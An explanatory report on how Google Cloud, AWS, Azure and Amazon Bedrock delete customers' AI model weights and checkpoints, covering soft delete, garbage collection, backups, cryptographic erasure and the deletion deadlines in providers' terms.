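# How cloud providers delete customers' AI model weights, and what their contracts guarantee

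## Where a lab's weights sit in a rented cloud, and what deletion can mean

A large trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and a modest amount of software can run the model without asking the company that made it. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, keep many copies of their weights on machines and storage rented from a cloud provider.

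When a lab deletes one of these copies, it usually sends a request to the provider, whose software erases the copy on the provider's schedule. A contract between the two companies sets out what the provider owes if a copy survives. The deletion window is the time from the request until the provider holds no recoverable copy. Google Cloud, one of the largest providers, commits to a window of at most about six months. So after a lab retires a model or moves it elsewhere, the provider may for some time still hold a copy that the lab can no longer inspect.

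### Weights, checkpoints and a 2-terabyte file

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per number. A format that uses one byte per number would halve that. The one trillion figure is only an illustration, because the leading labs do not publish the sizes of their models. Two terabytes fits on a single consumer solid-state drive, and copying it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary connection speed inside a data center.

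A lab rarely has just one such file. Training takes weeks or months and hardware fails, so engineers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one when something breaks. A checkpoint meant for restarting also contains training state, mainly the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need this state. In a common setup it adds 12 bytes per parameter, which takes the example from 2 terabytes to 14.

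Suppose the lab saves one full checkpoint a day for 90 days and keeps them all. It then has 1,260 terabytes to delete, and the last several checkpoints are probably almost as good as the finished model. Deleting the model means finding and deleting every checkpoint, as well as the copies that engineers leave on the local drives of the servers that run the model so that a server can restart without fetching 2 terabytes over the network again.

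### Whose machines these are

OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, a company that runs data centers full of AI chips. CoreWeave (2025) announced the companies' third contract in September 2025 and said it was for training OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models, so the weights involved are the valuable ones. OpenAI's other suppliers include Oracle, which insisted in November 2026 that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), and TensorWave, a smaller firm that agreed the same month to supply capacity built on AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

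Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, rents from even more companies. Amazon is its primary cloud provider, and Anthropic (2026) says it uses over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It rents TPUs, Google's own AI chips, under a deal announced in Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025). It enlarged that deal in April 2026 with a joint agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). In November 2025, it announced an agreement with Microsoft for capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Anthropic, 2025). A deal with SpaceX gives Anthropic access to Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to both Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). The two companies have since widened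 that deal, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, as reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

The value of the CoreWeave deal is the hardest to estimate. CoreWeave (2026) announced a multi-year agreement and said that nine of the ten leading AI model providers now use its platform. Its chief executive called the contract "multibillion-dollar" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026), but the companies would not give a figure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, did not find the deal in either company's securities filings.

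| Lab | Provider | What the lab has agreed to rent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to about $22.4 billion across three contracts, March to September 2025 | CoreWeave |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts over six years | Dina |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts; more than $100 billion over ten years | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Google | Over 1 gigawatt due in 2026 | Anthropic |
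| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of Azure capacity, as first announced | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Forlini |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Multi-year, amount undisclosed | CoreWeave |

Even if it never uses the capacity, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to its amended prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A lab in that position would find it hard to leave a provider over a deletion clause. By contrast, either party could terminate the original SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). A lab leaving a data center on those terms would have to move its weights out and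 get them deleted quickly.

Several of the providers also build rival models. Forlini reports that Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors that may "gain insight" into its business. SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of the two sites covered by its agreements with Anthropic. This isn't evidence that anyone at these companies has looked at a customer's weights, but it gives them more reason to be interested in leftover copies of weights than in ordinary customer data such as old payroll records. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (the RSP is Anthropic's safety policy) argues that a lab's weights can be no more secure than its compute providers.

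Anthropic has begun planning its own data centers under the name Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will still secure the buildings and power, manage the sites, and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic.

### Three ways to rent, and who controls what

The announcements by Anthropic and CoreWeave cover chips, power and money, but not who stores the checkpoints or holds the encryption keys. That depends on what the lab rents.

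In the simplest case, the lab uploads its 2-terabyte file to a storage service and gets back a name it can use to retrieve the file later. The provider owns the drives, chooses which of them hold the file, and moves it when hardware fails. Google Cloud encrypts all customer data that it stores, as the other large providers also do by default, and the provider normally keeps the keys. A lab can instead choose a customer-managed key, whose use and destruction it controls, although the key is usually still stored in the provider's key service. The lab can see and delete the extra copies it made itself, for instance in a second region, but it has no access to the backups that the provider makes for its own disaster recovery.

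With bare metal, the lab rents whole physical servers and runs its own operating system on them. It formats the drives and can encrypt them with keys that the provider never receives. Usually nobody backs up the drives unless the lab arranges it. The provider still owns the hardware and has physical access to it, and at the end of the lease it takes back the drives with whatever is on them. But large clusters usually come with shared network storage as well. If the provider runs that storage, a checkpoint saved there is in the same position as a file in a storage service.

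In some AI services, the provider itself runs the model. Businesses can use Claude through their existing cloud accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, but a listing in a provider's catalogue doesn't establish who runs the model, because the provider can also pass requests to servers that the lab operates. If the provider's machines do the computing, they need the weights in usable form. The provider then operates the disks and the backups, and even if the lab controls an encryption key, the service must be able to use that key whenever the model runs. How far the lab can limit the provider's access to the weights depends on an agreement that outsiders can rarely read.

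A model can easily be in all three places at once, with training checkpoints on a bare-metal cluster, an archive copy in a storage service and a working copy behind Bedrock. Each copy has to be deleted separately, and the lab has more control over some than others.

### Replicas, backups and the delay they cause

Drives fail all the time in a large data center, so a provider that kept one copy of each file would lose customers' data every day. Storage systems keep several live copies, called replicas, on different machines and sometimes in different buildings or regions. If a drive fails, the system reads from another replica and makes a new one. Replicas also let many machines read the same data quickly. Three full replicas of the example file take up 6 terabytes. Large systems often split files into pieces and spread them, with some redundancy, over many drives.

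Replicas don't protect against mistakes, because they copy every change to the original, including when an engineer deletes the wrong file or a software bug corrupts it. Providers therefore also keep backups, which are snapshots of the system at an earlier time, stored separately so that later changes don't affect them. Google Cloud calls the two active storage systems and backup storage systems in a description of its process last updated in May 2024. It takes full snapshots and incremental ones, which record only what has changed, on daily, weekly and monthly cycles.

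Both designs slow deletion down, for different reasons. On the live systems, the provider has to apply the deletion to every replica, and marking the space as free and overwriting it later takes less work than rewriting a huge shared table each time a customer removes something. With backups, the delay is largely intentional, because a backup that lost deleted files at once would be useless for recovering a file deleted by mistake. A snapshot also typically holds many customers' data in one large block, so the provider doesn't remove single files from it. It waits until the whole snapshot is old enough to retire, then overwrites it with newer ones. If the lab deletes its file on a Tuesday, Wednesday's backup will no longer include it as a live file, but Monday's backup will keep it until that backup is overwritten.

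### Four things "deleted" can mean

In the weakest sense of deletion, the customer can no longer reach the data. The file disappears from the lab's list, and a request for it returns an error. Every byte may still be in place, because many services begin with soft deletion, a recovery period in which someone can reverse the request. During that period, an attacker needs little more than the right to reverse it. If the service lets customers restore their own files, an administrator's stolen password is enough. If only the provider can restore them, the attacker needs an employee or contractor with access to the relevant systems, or has to break into those systems. Encryption offers little protection, because the keys still exist and the storage service automatically decrypts the file for any request it accepts as authorized.

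Logical deletion goes further by removing the live system's record of where the file was and releasing the space for new data. The old bytes remain on the drives until new data overwrites them. To recover the 2-terabyte file from those bytes, an attacker would need access to the raw storage beneath the normal interface, a way to identify the file's blocks among an enormous number of others and put them in order, and the keys to decrypt them. The attacker would also have to finish before the system reused too much of the space, which would be hard even for an insider. A backup from before the deletion is a much easier target because it still contains the whole file. To recover the file from it, the attacker would need access to the backup system and a working key.

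The third meaning, cryptographic erasure, is that the data has become unreadable because its keys are gone. Google Cloud counts this as a form of logical deletion, but it differs for an attacker because destroying one small key makes every replica and backup encrypted under it unreadable, wherever they are. The encrypted 2 terabytes may stay in a backup for months more, but to read them an attacker would need a surviving copy of the key or would have to break the encryption, which nobody is known to be able to do with the ciphers that providers normally use. Providers usually encrypt one key with another, so "the key" is really a small chain of keys, and erasure works only if no usable copy of the key survives. Destroying the key also doesn't affect copies of the weights that were never encrypted with it, such as the one an engineer left on a server's local drive.

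Finally, the provider may have sanitized the drive, erasing or destroying it so thoroughly that even laboratory equipment could recover nothing. An attacker would then have to find another copy of the weights. Google overwrites retired hard drives with zeros and checks the result, and crushes or shreds those it cannot erase. But providers sanitize a device when it leaves service or changes hands, not when a customer deletes a file. After a lab deletes a checkpoint from a storage service, the drives that held it may go on serving other customers for years. Sanitization matters far more on bare metal, where the lab hands back the very drives that held its weights.

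These states don't have to occur in order, and different copies of one file can be in different states on the same day. Three weeks after the request, the live replicas of the example file might be partly overwritten and one failed drive might already be shredded, while a monthly backup still holds all 2 terabytes, which anyone with access to that backup and the key could read.

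## How Google Cloud deletes data, stage by stage

Google Cloud divides deletion into four stages: the customer's request, soft deletion, logical deletion from active systems, and expiration from backups. It gives a time for each stage after the request, but commits only to the total of about six months. The shorter times are goals, typical values, or upper limits on optional steps.

Suppose a lab deletes its 2-terabyte file from Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, on 1 January 2027. On the same day, it deletes a second copy from the disk of a virtual machine, a rented server that Google simulates in software. Google documents different methods for deleting the two copies.

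### The request

Cloud Storage keeps files in containers called buckets. Each bucket belongs to a project, which groups services a customer uses and pays for together. The customer can delete one file, a bucket or the whole project, and Google can start the deletion itself when a customer leaves.

Some settings prevent the deletion process from starting. A retention lock blocks deletion until a date the customer has set. If the bucket keeps old versions of files, an ordinary deletion only turns the current version into an old one, which the lab then has to delete separately. An engineer could easily overlook this, because the file disappears from the normal listing whether or not an old version remains.

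Once Google has a valid request, it typically marks the data for deletion immediately. Its goal is to do so within 24 hours.

### Two recovery periods

Cloud Storage has a feature called soft delete, which keeps deleted files for a recovery period that the customer controls. The default is seven days. During this period, nobody can read or change the file, but a user with the right permission can restore it, which creates a new live copy. The lab also keeps paying to store the deleted file.

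The customer can choose any soft delete period from 7 to 90 days, or turn the feature off. A new setting applies only to files deleted afterwards, and the customer can't shorten the period for a file that is already soft-deleted. So a lab that wants its weights gone quickly has to turn soft delete off before deleting them. Some buckets, such as the single-zone ones that use a feature called Rapid Bucket, don't support soft delete.

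Separately, Google may keep the data for an internal recovery period of up to 30 days, depending on the service and the kind of request. It names Bigtable, one of its databases, as an example but does not list every service that does this.

*Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large systems, explains why the company doesn't destroy deleted data immediately. Google's engineers found that the worst sudden data losses came from developers working on deletion code in systems they didn't know well. To guard against this, they make deleted data inaccessible to the customer's application at once but keep it for up to a few weeks in case someone made a mistake. They also warn that a long delay is impractical for systems that must guarantee prompt destruction.

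In the same chapter, the engineers say some staff may still have access to soft-deleted data for administrative purposes, including legal discovery, user support, recovery of hijacked accounts and troubleshooting. They are mostly describing consumer products such as Gmail, so the list may not match what Google Cloud's staff can do with a customer's files.

A support forum thread is more direct evidence. In *Restore a deleted cloud storage bucket*, Alex (2022) asked for help after a startup deleted the bucket that held all its images, with no backup. Alex understood Google's public policy to be that nobody could restore a deleted bucket, but a Google support employee offered to try. Google would try only once per customer, only for recent deletions and only after several levels of approval, and it didn't guarantee success. Alex opened a case three days after the deletion, and the thread ends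 there, so it isn't clear whether the attempt worked. But Google evidently had a method, which customers couldn't use themselves, for restoring a deleted bucket, and the required approvals would have made it hard for one employee to use it casually.

### Shutting down a whole project

A lab that leaves Google Cloud may shut down an entire project instead of deleting files one at a time. Google then sends a suspension signal to the products that hold data under the project's unique number. Compute Engine, which runs virtual machines, suspends the project's operations, and the project's Bigtable tables enter the internal recovery period of up to 30 days. When that period ends, Google sends the products another signal to start logical deletion. It waits for the products to acknowledge this signal, and resends it if necessary.

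The privacy engineer Kissner explains in *Data retention in a distributed system* why broadcasting a deletion notice once isn't enough. Notices wait in a queue when the receiving system is offline, and during a long outage the queue can run out of space and lose some of them. A program can also receive a notice and then crash before acting on it.

Repeating the signal fixes a lost notice, because Google resends it when no acknowledgement arrives. It fixes the crash only if a product finishes deleting before it acknowledges, and Google doesn't specify whether products do. Kissner recommends keeping a permanent list of the identifiers whose data should be gone and repeatedly checking the storage systems against it. Google may well do something similar internally, but its public description covers nothing after the acknowledgements.

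The customer sees only part of this process. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, the project spends 30 days in a state labeled DELETE_REQUESTED, during which an owner can restore it, though its Cloud Storage files may disappear after seven days. After the 30 days, Google describes the project and all its data as permanently deleted. This must mean only that the customer can no longer recover them, because on Google's own timings the data may remain in active systems for another month and in backups for another five months.

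### Garbage collection and compaction

After any recovery period, Google deletes the data from its active systems, generally finishing about two months after the deletion request. It takes this long mostly because of garbage collection, the routine that finds data a storage system no longer uses and frees its space.

Google uses Bigtable to illustrate the process, and *Bigtable* (Chang, Dean and colleagues, 2006) describes the original design. A lab would be unlikely to keep weights there, because a row can hold at most 256 megabytes and the example file would need more than 7,800 rows. The design still helps explain why deleted data lingers.

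Bigtable never edits a data file after writing it. It collects new entries in memory and writes them to disk as a new file once there are enough. To delete a record, it adds an entry that hides the record from anyone reading the table, but the record stays in an older file.

Reading gets slower as the files accumulate, so Bigtable regularly merges several of them into one, a process called compaction. A partial merge may have to keep the entry that hides a deleted record, since the record itself could be in a file that wasn't part of the merge. A major compaction rewrites all the files for one section of a table into a single new file and leaves out both the deleted records and the entries that hid them.

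The old files are now obsolete but still on the disk. Bigtable removes them with a method called mark-and-sweep. It lists every file, checks a table that records which files are in use, and deletes the rest.

This method is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on a deletion notice arriving. If a run fails, the next run deletes the obsolete files because they are still missing from the in-use table. Kissner calls mark-and-sweep the standard way to keep copies consistent with the original, and says it may delete too much but is very unlikely to delete too little.

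In 2006 Bigtable kept its files in the Google File System, which added another delay to deletion. According to lecture slides by the computer scientist Pallickara, the file system first gave a deleted file a hidden name. After three days it removed that name, and a separate scan then looked for pieces of data that no longer belonged to any file.

Google's current documentation is less detailed but consistent with this account. After a delete request, Bigtable users can't read the data, and compaction removes it up to a week later, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Garbage collection overview* states that customers can't change the timing of garbage collection.

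Google's only explanation for allowing two months rather than a week is that two months is typically enough for two major garbage-collection cycles, which implies that some part of its storage runs on a cycle of roughly a month. Google doesn't explain why it allows for two cycles, but a likely reason is that a file can miss the first one. If the lab deletes its file just after a scan has recorded it as in use, the file won't be removed until the next cycle.

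For its computing, storage and database products other than Cloud Storage, Google says it marks the space held by deleted data as available and overwrites it over time. This general approach covers the lab's copy on the virtual machine's disk. Google gives no separate figure for how long the old bytes last once the space is free.

### Why Cloud Storage also destroys keys

For files in Cloud Storage, Google also uses cryptographic erasure, which lets it complete logical deletion before it has overwritten every block.

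Google doesn't explain why it describes this method only for Cloud Storage. One plausible reason is that each file in Cloud Storage is a separate object that the customer deletes as a whole, so Google can give it keys that protect nothing else. A database packs many records into shared files, so destroying a file's key would also destroy records that the customer wants to keep. This explanation works less well for a virtual machine's disk, which a customer can also delete as a whole and could have its own key.

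Google also gives no specific time for destroying the keys. It can't destroy them while the customer can still restore the file, so with the default setting the earliest date for the example is 8 January, and it may wait longer. The support employee who replied to Alex thought a restoration might still be possible days after the deletion, at a time when Cloud Storage had no soft delete feature for customers. If a restoration was possible, Google must still have had the keys. Until Google destroys them, the file in Cloud Storage is as readable to someone with internal access as the copy on the virtual machine's disk.

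### Snapshots can outlive the file

Google doesn't publish how long it keeps its daily, weekly and monthly snapshots. Even a file that existed only briefly can have a long-lasting backup if Google took a snapshot while it existed. If the lab saves a checkpoint on 30 December and deletes it on 1 January, a monthly snapshot from 31 December could include it, and that copy could last for months after the deletion.

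If Google's snapshots cover the service where a lab keeps its checkpoints, they could accumulate many checkpoints during training. For example, a lab might save one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day for 90 days and keep each for a week. After the first week, seven checkpoints would exist on any given day, so each monthly snapshot would capture seven, or 98 terabytes. Three monthly snapshots would capture 21 of the 90 checkpoints. Weekly snapshots would capture nearly all 90, though Google probably keeps weekly snapshots for a shorter time.

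It is also unclear when Google could make the last snapshot containing a deleted file. Google stops copying data into backups once it has deleted the data from the active systems. Read literally, this means new backups could still include the file during the two months of active deletion. A snapshot made on day 59 would then have to expire within 121 days to meet the 180-day limit.

An earlier version of the white paper makes this harder to reconcile, because Google Cloud (2018) wrote in the opening summary that its backup systems keep snapshots for up to 180 days. If Google kept the snapshot from day 59 that long, it would last until day 239. Both statements can be true if Google leaves data marked for deletion out of new snapshots, or if it keeps the later snapshots for less than the maximum. The current version no longer includes the summary, so the summary may just have been loosely worded.

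Google's engineers describe one large recovery from backups in detail in *Data Integrity*. In February 2012 Google Music, a consumer service, started using a redesigned deletion system. A timing error made the system remove about 600,000 audio tracks that it should have kept, affecting 21,000 users. Google found the problem a month later. Trucks brought more than 5,000 encrypted backup tapes from offsite storage, and within about a week staff had restored 436,223 tracks, or 1.5 petabytes.

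That is slightly more than the 1,260 terabytes in a full set of 90 retained checkpoints. So a provider can restore this much data a month after deleting it, but this recovery took several teams, custom software and technicians loading tapes by hand. One employee could hardly have done it unnoticed. Restoring a single 2-terabyte file would be far less work, since it would take up only about seven tapes at the same average amount of data per tape.

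The other 161,000 or so tracks weren't on tape, because the faulty system had deleted them before Google backed them up. Some of a lab's short-lived checkpoints might also be deleted before Google backs them up.

### The example, day by day

The table shows how the Cloud Storage file is deleted, with soft delete at its default of seven days. The timeline starts with the lab's deletion command on 1 January 2027. Google's contract determines when the 180-day promise begins.

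| Date | Day | What happens | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | The file disappears from the normal listing | Normal behavior of the service |
| 2 January | 1 | Google has marked the data for deletion | Goal: within 24 hours |
| 8 January | 7 | The customer's chance to restore the file ends | Default setting: the customer can choose 7 to 90 days, or none |
| 31 January | 30 | Google's internal recovery period ends, if there was one | Stated maximum, depending on the service |
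| 2 March | 60 | Google has finished logical deletion from the active systems | Typical value: "about two months" |
| 30 June | 180 | The last backup containing the file has expired | Design target for backups, and a commitment for the whole process |

The file could become unrecoverable long before the end of June. Google says it may complete deletion from its active systems immediately, depending on replication and the timing of its garbage-collection cycle. If the lab has turned off soft delete and Google destroys the keys promptly, every encrypted copy, including backups, could become unreadable within days. The lab can't count on this, because Google promises nothing earlier than day 180.

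The 8 January row doesn't apply to the copy on the virtual machine's disk, because it comes from a Cloud Storage setting. The other dates are the same. But Google's general description doesn't include early destruction of keys for this copy, so the lab has more reason to take the later dates seriously.

### What Google's description leaves out

Google doesn't list which products' data goes into its internal backups. If Cloud Storage files never enter those backups, the last four months of the timeline may not apply to the weights in the example.

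Some evidence hints that these backups might not exist. Google's *Data Integrity* calculates that a single task would need about eight decades to read 700 petabytes of data just to check it. It recommends splitting the work up and copying only what has changed, so a service's size makes backups expensive but doesn't rule them out. The support employee who answered Alex wrote that if a deletion is too old, the bucket is gone for good. That could mean Google had no older backup of the bucket, or only that it wouldn't search through a giant snapshot for one customer. The evidence is too thin to settle whether backups exist, so a cautious lab should assume they do.

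Google also doesn't publish how often it misses its own deletion times. The closest information is in its general retention policy, which mainly covers people's Google accounts but is linked from its page on deleting cloud projects. In that policy, Google gives the same two months and six months, but says that maintenance, outages, and "bugs or failures in our protocols" may cause delays. It also says it has systems designed to detect and fix such problems.

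How well those systems work is hard to judge from outside, partly because customers can't tell when a system keeps a file it should have deleted. Google Music's engineers learned of their bug because a user complained that tracks were being skipped, but a failure to delete produces no such symptom. Kissner therefore advises engineers to inspect the stored data directly instead of relying on the deletion software's reports, and to run deletions more often than the deadline requires so that there is time to fix a failure. Google typically deletes data from its active systems in two months, within a six-month limit, which leaves time for repairs. The backups may have no such margin, because six months is both the design target and the limit.

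None of Google's descriptions of the process mentions telling the customer when the last backup has expired and deletion is complete. When a customer shuts down a project, Google Cloud emails the person who did it and the project's technical contacts, but only at the start of the process. The customer can then look up the project's status during the 30-day recovery period. The acknowledgements from individual products go to Google. *Deleting your data in Google Cloud Platform* (Chiang, 2018), a Google product manager's post announcing the white paper, treats the data's disappearance from the customer's interface, which happens on day 0 for the example file, as confirmation of the request.

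### What has changed since 2018

Google's published deletion process has barely changed in eight years. The 2018 white paper has the same four stages and the same figures (24 hours, 30 days, two months and 180 days) as the May 2024 revision, which Google Cloud was still publishing in September 2026. Most of the edits are small. Compute Engine replaced App Engine, a service for running web applications, as the example of a product that suspends a project's operations, and Google dropped the summary with the 180-day snapshots. The figures may be unchanged because the underlying systems are stable, or because Google chose limits loose enough to still hold after several redesigns.

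The change that matters most to a lab is soft delete, which Google introduced in March 2024 and turned on for all new and existing Cloud Storage buckets, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*. Google did this because customers were worried about accidental and malicious deletion. But after a company deletes its weights, the same default gives anyone who steals a sufficiently powerful account a week to restore them. Google's description of its deletion process, revised two months later, still doesn't mention soft delete by name, so a lab that reads only that document could miss the one part of the deletion schedule it can shorten with a setting.

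## How AWS, Azure and hosted AI services delete data

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes much less about deletion than Google does. It tells customers what they will see after they delete a file, a disk or an account, but gives no deadline for removing internal copies. Microsoft does give figures for Azure, but the most specific ones come from a 2017 interview with one of its program managers, so they may be out of date.

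### Files in Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is AWS's counterpart to Google's Cloud Storage and also keeps files in buckets. If a bucket doesn't keep old versions of files, deleting a file removes it permanently, according to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*. AWS doesn't describe a default recovery period like Google's seven days.

If an S3 bucket keeps old versions, an ordinary delete command leaves the data in place, as in Cloud Storage. S3 only adds a "delete marker" as the newest version. To delete the data, the lab has to give the ID of the version that holds it. Until then, anyone with permission to delete the marker can restore the file. AWS's *Overview of Security Processes* (2016) explains that authorized users can also read an older version directly by its ID, so a thief might not need to restore the file first.

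Some buckets require a code from a separate authentication device before S3 will permanently delete a version. An engineer without the device can still run an ordinary delete command, but this only hides the weights.

AWS recommends keeping old versions of files to protect against accidental deletion, and suggests copying files to buckets in other locations for the same reason. This is good advice for most data, but a lab that follows it has more copies to find when it wants to delete its weights.

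A large checkpoint can also contain too many files to delete with one command. If the lab splits a 14-terabyte checkpoint into 5-gigabyte pieces, it has 2,800 files to delete, and S3 accepts at most 1,000 per command. For large jobs, AWS suggests lifecycle rules, which delete files automatically according to their age, name or size. S3 can notify the customer when a rule permanently deletes a version, and sends a different notice when the rule has only added a delete marker. A lab can use these notices to find files that it has hidden but not deleted, but it can't use them to confirm that AWS has removed the underlying data from its drives.

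According to AWS's 2016 paper, when a customer deletes a file, S3 immediately starts removing the link between the file's name and its stored data, and generally finishes within several seconds. After that, nobody can reach the file remotely, and AWS reclaims the space. AWS didn't say how long reclaiming takes or when new data overwrites the old. S3 stores each file redundantly on several devices in several buildings, so parts of the example file could remain on many drives until new data overwrites them.

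S3's encryption could shorten that period. In 2016, each file that S3 encrypted had its own key, which AWS kept on different machines from the data. AWS could make a deleted file unreadable by destroying its key, as Google does in Cloud Storage, but AWS didn't mention doing this.

AWS also didn't describe any separate backups of S3. It attributed the service's reliability to multiple live copies and regular checks for corruption, and offered versioning so that customers could recover from their own mistakes. S3 may therefore have nothing like Google's monthly snapshots, so deleted weights could become unrecoverable much sooner than at Google. But this is weak evidence, because the paper is ten years old and AWS may have had backups it didn't mention or added them since.

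### Disks and their snapshots

A server rented from AWS usually keeps its files on a virtual disk, called a volume, from a service named Amazon EBS. If the lab copies its 2-terabyte file to a volume to run the model and later shuts the server down for good, the weights may remain on the volume. By default, AWS deletes the volume that holds the server's operating system but keeps any additional volumes the customer attached at launch, according to AWS's *Features and benefits of Amazon EBS volumes*. A file that large would probably be on an additional volume.

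If the lab deletes the volume itself, "its data is gone," according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026), a draft guide for the company's European cloud. The data is gone for the lab, unless it has set up a rule that sends deleted volumes to a Recycle Bin. On the physical drives, AWS overwrites the space with zeros or random-looking data before assigning it to a new volume, which stops the next customer from reading the weights. But AWS sets no time limit for overwriting, so the old data could remain indefinitely if no new volume needs the space.

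The lab can overwrite the volume itself before deleting it, instead of waiting for AWS to do so. At one gigabyte per second, overwriting 2 terabytes would take about 33 minutes. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EBS* assures customers that the overwrite reaches the underlying storage, but the lab has to trust AWS on this because it sees only the virtual disk.

Overwriting a volume doesn't change its snapshots, which are backups that the customer makes and AWS stores in S3. Snapshots after the first are incremental, meaning they save only the data that changed since the previous snapshot. If the lab puts the weights on a volume on Monday and takes snapshots on Monday and Tuesday, deleting only Monday's snapshot doesn't remove the weights, because AWS keeps any data required to restore the volume from Tuesday's snapshot.

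A snapshot can contain a file that an engineer had already deleted, because it can include space that the operating system has freed but not yet overwritten. Customers can also share snapshots with other AWS accounts, which can then use them to create volumes that the original owner can't delete.

### Closing an AWS account

A lab that leaves AWS can close its account without deleting anything first. For 90 days after closing the account, the lab can reopen it by contacting support and paying what it owes. According to AWS, nobody can use the stored content in the usual way unless the lab reopens the account, and reopening it also restores any access the lab had granted to other accounts.

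If the lab closed its account on 1 January 2027, the 90 days would end on 1 April. AWS would then delete the content, but it doesn't say when it would finish. At the start of the 90 days, AWS emails the customer to confirm that the account is closed. It doesn't mention a later email to confirm that the content has been deleted.

The standard contract doesn't set a deadline either. In the May 2026 version of its service terms, AWS agrees to delete content after an account closes "in accordance with the technical documentation." The documentation for S3, EBS and account closure gives no deadline for deleting internal copies. Neither do AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* or its table of services from which customers can delete data, which includes S3, EBS and Bedrock. AWS customers can download an independent auditor's report that covers the disposal of their content, so it may contain more detail.

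Although AWS publishes no deadline, it may well overwrite most deleted data within days, because unused storage costs money. But a lab can't plan around an unpublished deadline, and would find it hard to argue that AWS had missed one.

### Azure files, while the customer stays

According to Microsoft's *Data security Q&A with John Molesky, Azure Security Engineering* (2017), Azure's storage service keeps three copies of each stored file, called a blob, in one facility, or six across two regions if the customer pays for extra protection. With six copies, the example file takes up 12 terabytes.

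When a customer deletes a blob, Azure immediately removes the pointer it uses to find the data, then does the same in the second region slightly later. The space is then free for new data, and Molesky said overwriting it rarely takes more than two days, depending on how busy the disks are.

Molesky's two days and the two months that Google typically needs for its active systems measure different things. Google's figure covers logical deletion across many kinds of products, while Molesky was describing how quickly one storage system reuses its disks. He described typical behavior and didn't promise a maximum. The interview doesn't cover internal backups, so full deletion may take longer than two days even if his figure still holds.

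A lab can't speed this up in Azure by overwriting the file, though that method works on an AWS volume. Azure writes new data to a fresh place on the disk, so the old data stays where it was. If the customer has turned on Azure's soft delete feature, overwriting also makes Azure save a recoverable snapshot of the earlier contents, according to Nasuni, which sells file storage built on public clouds.

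Deleting a whole storage account, which holds a customer's blobs, takes longer than deleting the blobs one by one. In 2017, Microsoft kept a deleted storage account for two weeks in case the customer had deleted it by mistake. An older Microsoft post gives the same period. Molesky advised customers who wanted to avoid the delay to delete the individual blobs first.

Microsoft sets a maximum of 30 days for removing content that a user or administrator actively deletes, but only in Microsoft 365, its office software package. Azure uses different storage systems, so this limit doesn't show how long deletion takes there.

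### When an Azure subscription ends

Microsoft sets a more definite schedule for customers who leave. When a paid subscription ends, it keeps the data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it or renew. Microsoft says it then deletes the data, including cached and backup copies, within another 90 days for the services this commitment covers. If the lab's subscription ended on 1 January 2027, the recovery period would last until 1 April and the deletion deadline would be 30 June, the same date as in the Google example.

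Microsoft sends several notices before it deletes the data. It doesn't mention sending one afterwards.

At all three companies, the default recovery period is longer for a whole project, account or subscription than for a single file. This suits most customers, because losing a whole account by mistake would be disastrous. But a lab that wants its weights gone quickly needs to delete every file, version and snapshot before closing the account.

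### Models that customers put on Bedrock

A checkpoint in S3 or Azure storage is a file like any other. AI services such as Amazon Bedrock also run models, which creates copies outside the customer's own storage.

A customer can import its own version of an openly published model, such as Meta's Llama, into Bedrock, or fine-tune one of the models Bedrock offers by training it further on the customer's own examples. In both cases AWS stores and manages the resulting model, as it explains in *Encryption of imported custom models* and *Encryption of custom models*. There are usually at least two copies of an imported model, because the original files stay in the customer's own storage.

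Removing a model can take more than one command. The command described in AWS's *DeleteCustomModelDeployment* stops a running deployment and removes it from the account, but leaves the model's weights in place. A separate command deletes the model. If the customer made the model by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, they must delete the deployment first, according to AWS's *Delete a custom model*.

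Bedrock responds to a successful command to delete an imported model with only a success code and an empty message, according to AWS's *DeleteImportedModel*. AWS doesn't say whether the model's data has been erased from its drives by then, how long any remaining copies might last, or whether it keeps backups. It does say that once a fine-tuning job is complete, Bedrock stores none of the data the customer supplied for it.

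By default, Bedrock encrypts these models with keys that AWS owns and the customer can't see. If the customer chooses a customer-managed key instead, Bedrock needs the customer's permission to use it. AWS says it automatically ends that permission when the customer deletes the model. The customer can also withdraw permission earlier, and Bedrock then loses access to the encrypted model. Bedrock's requests to use the key appear in the customer's activity logs, which provide some evidence of what happened, unlike the empty success message.

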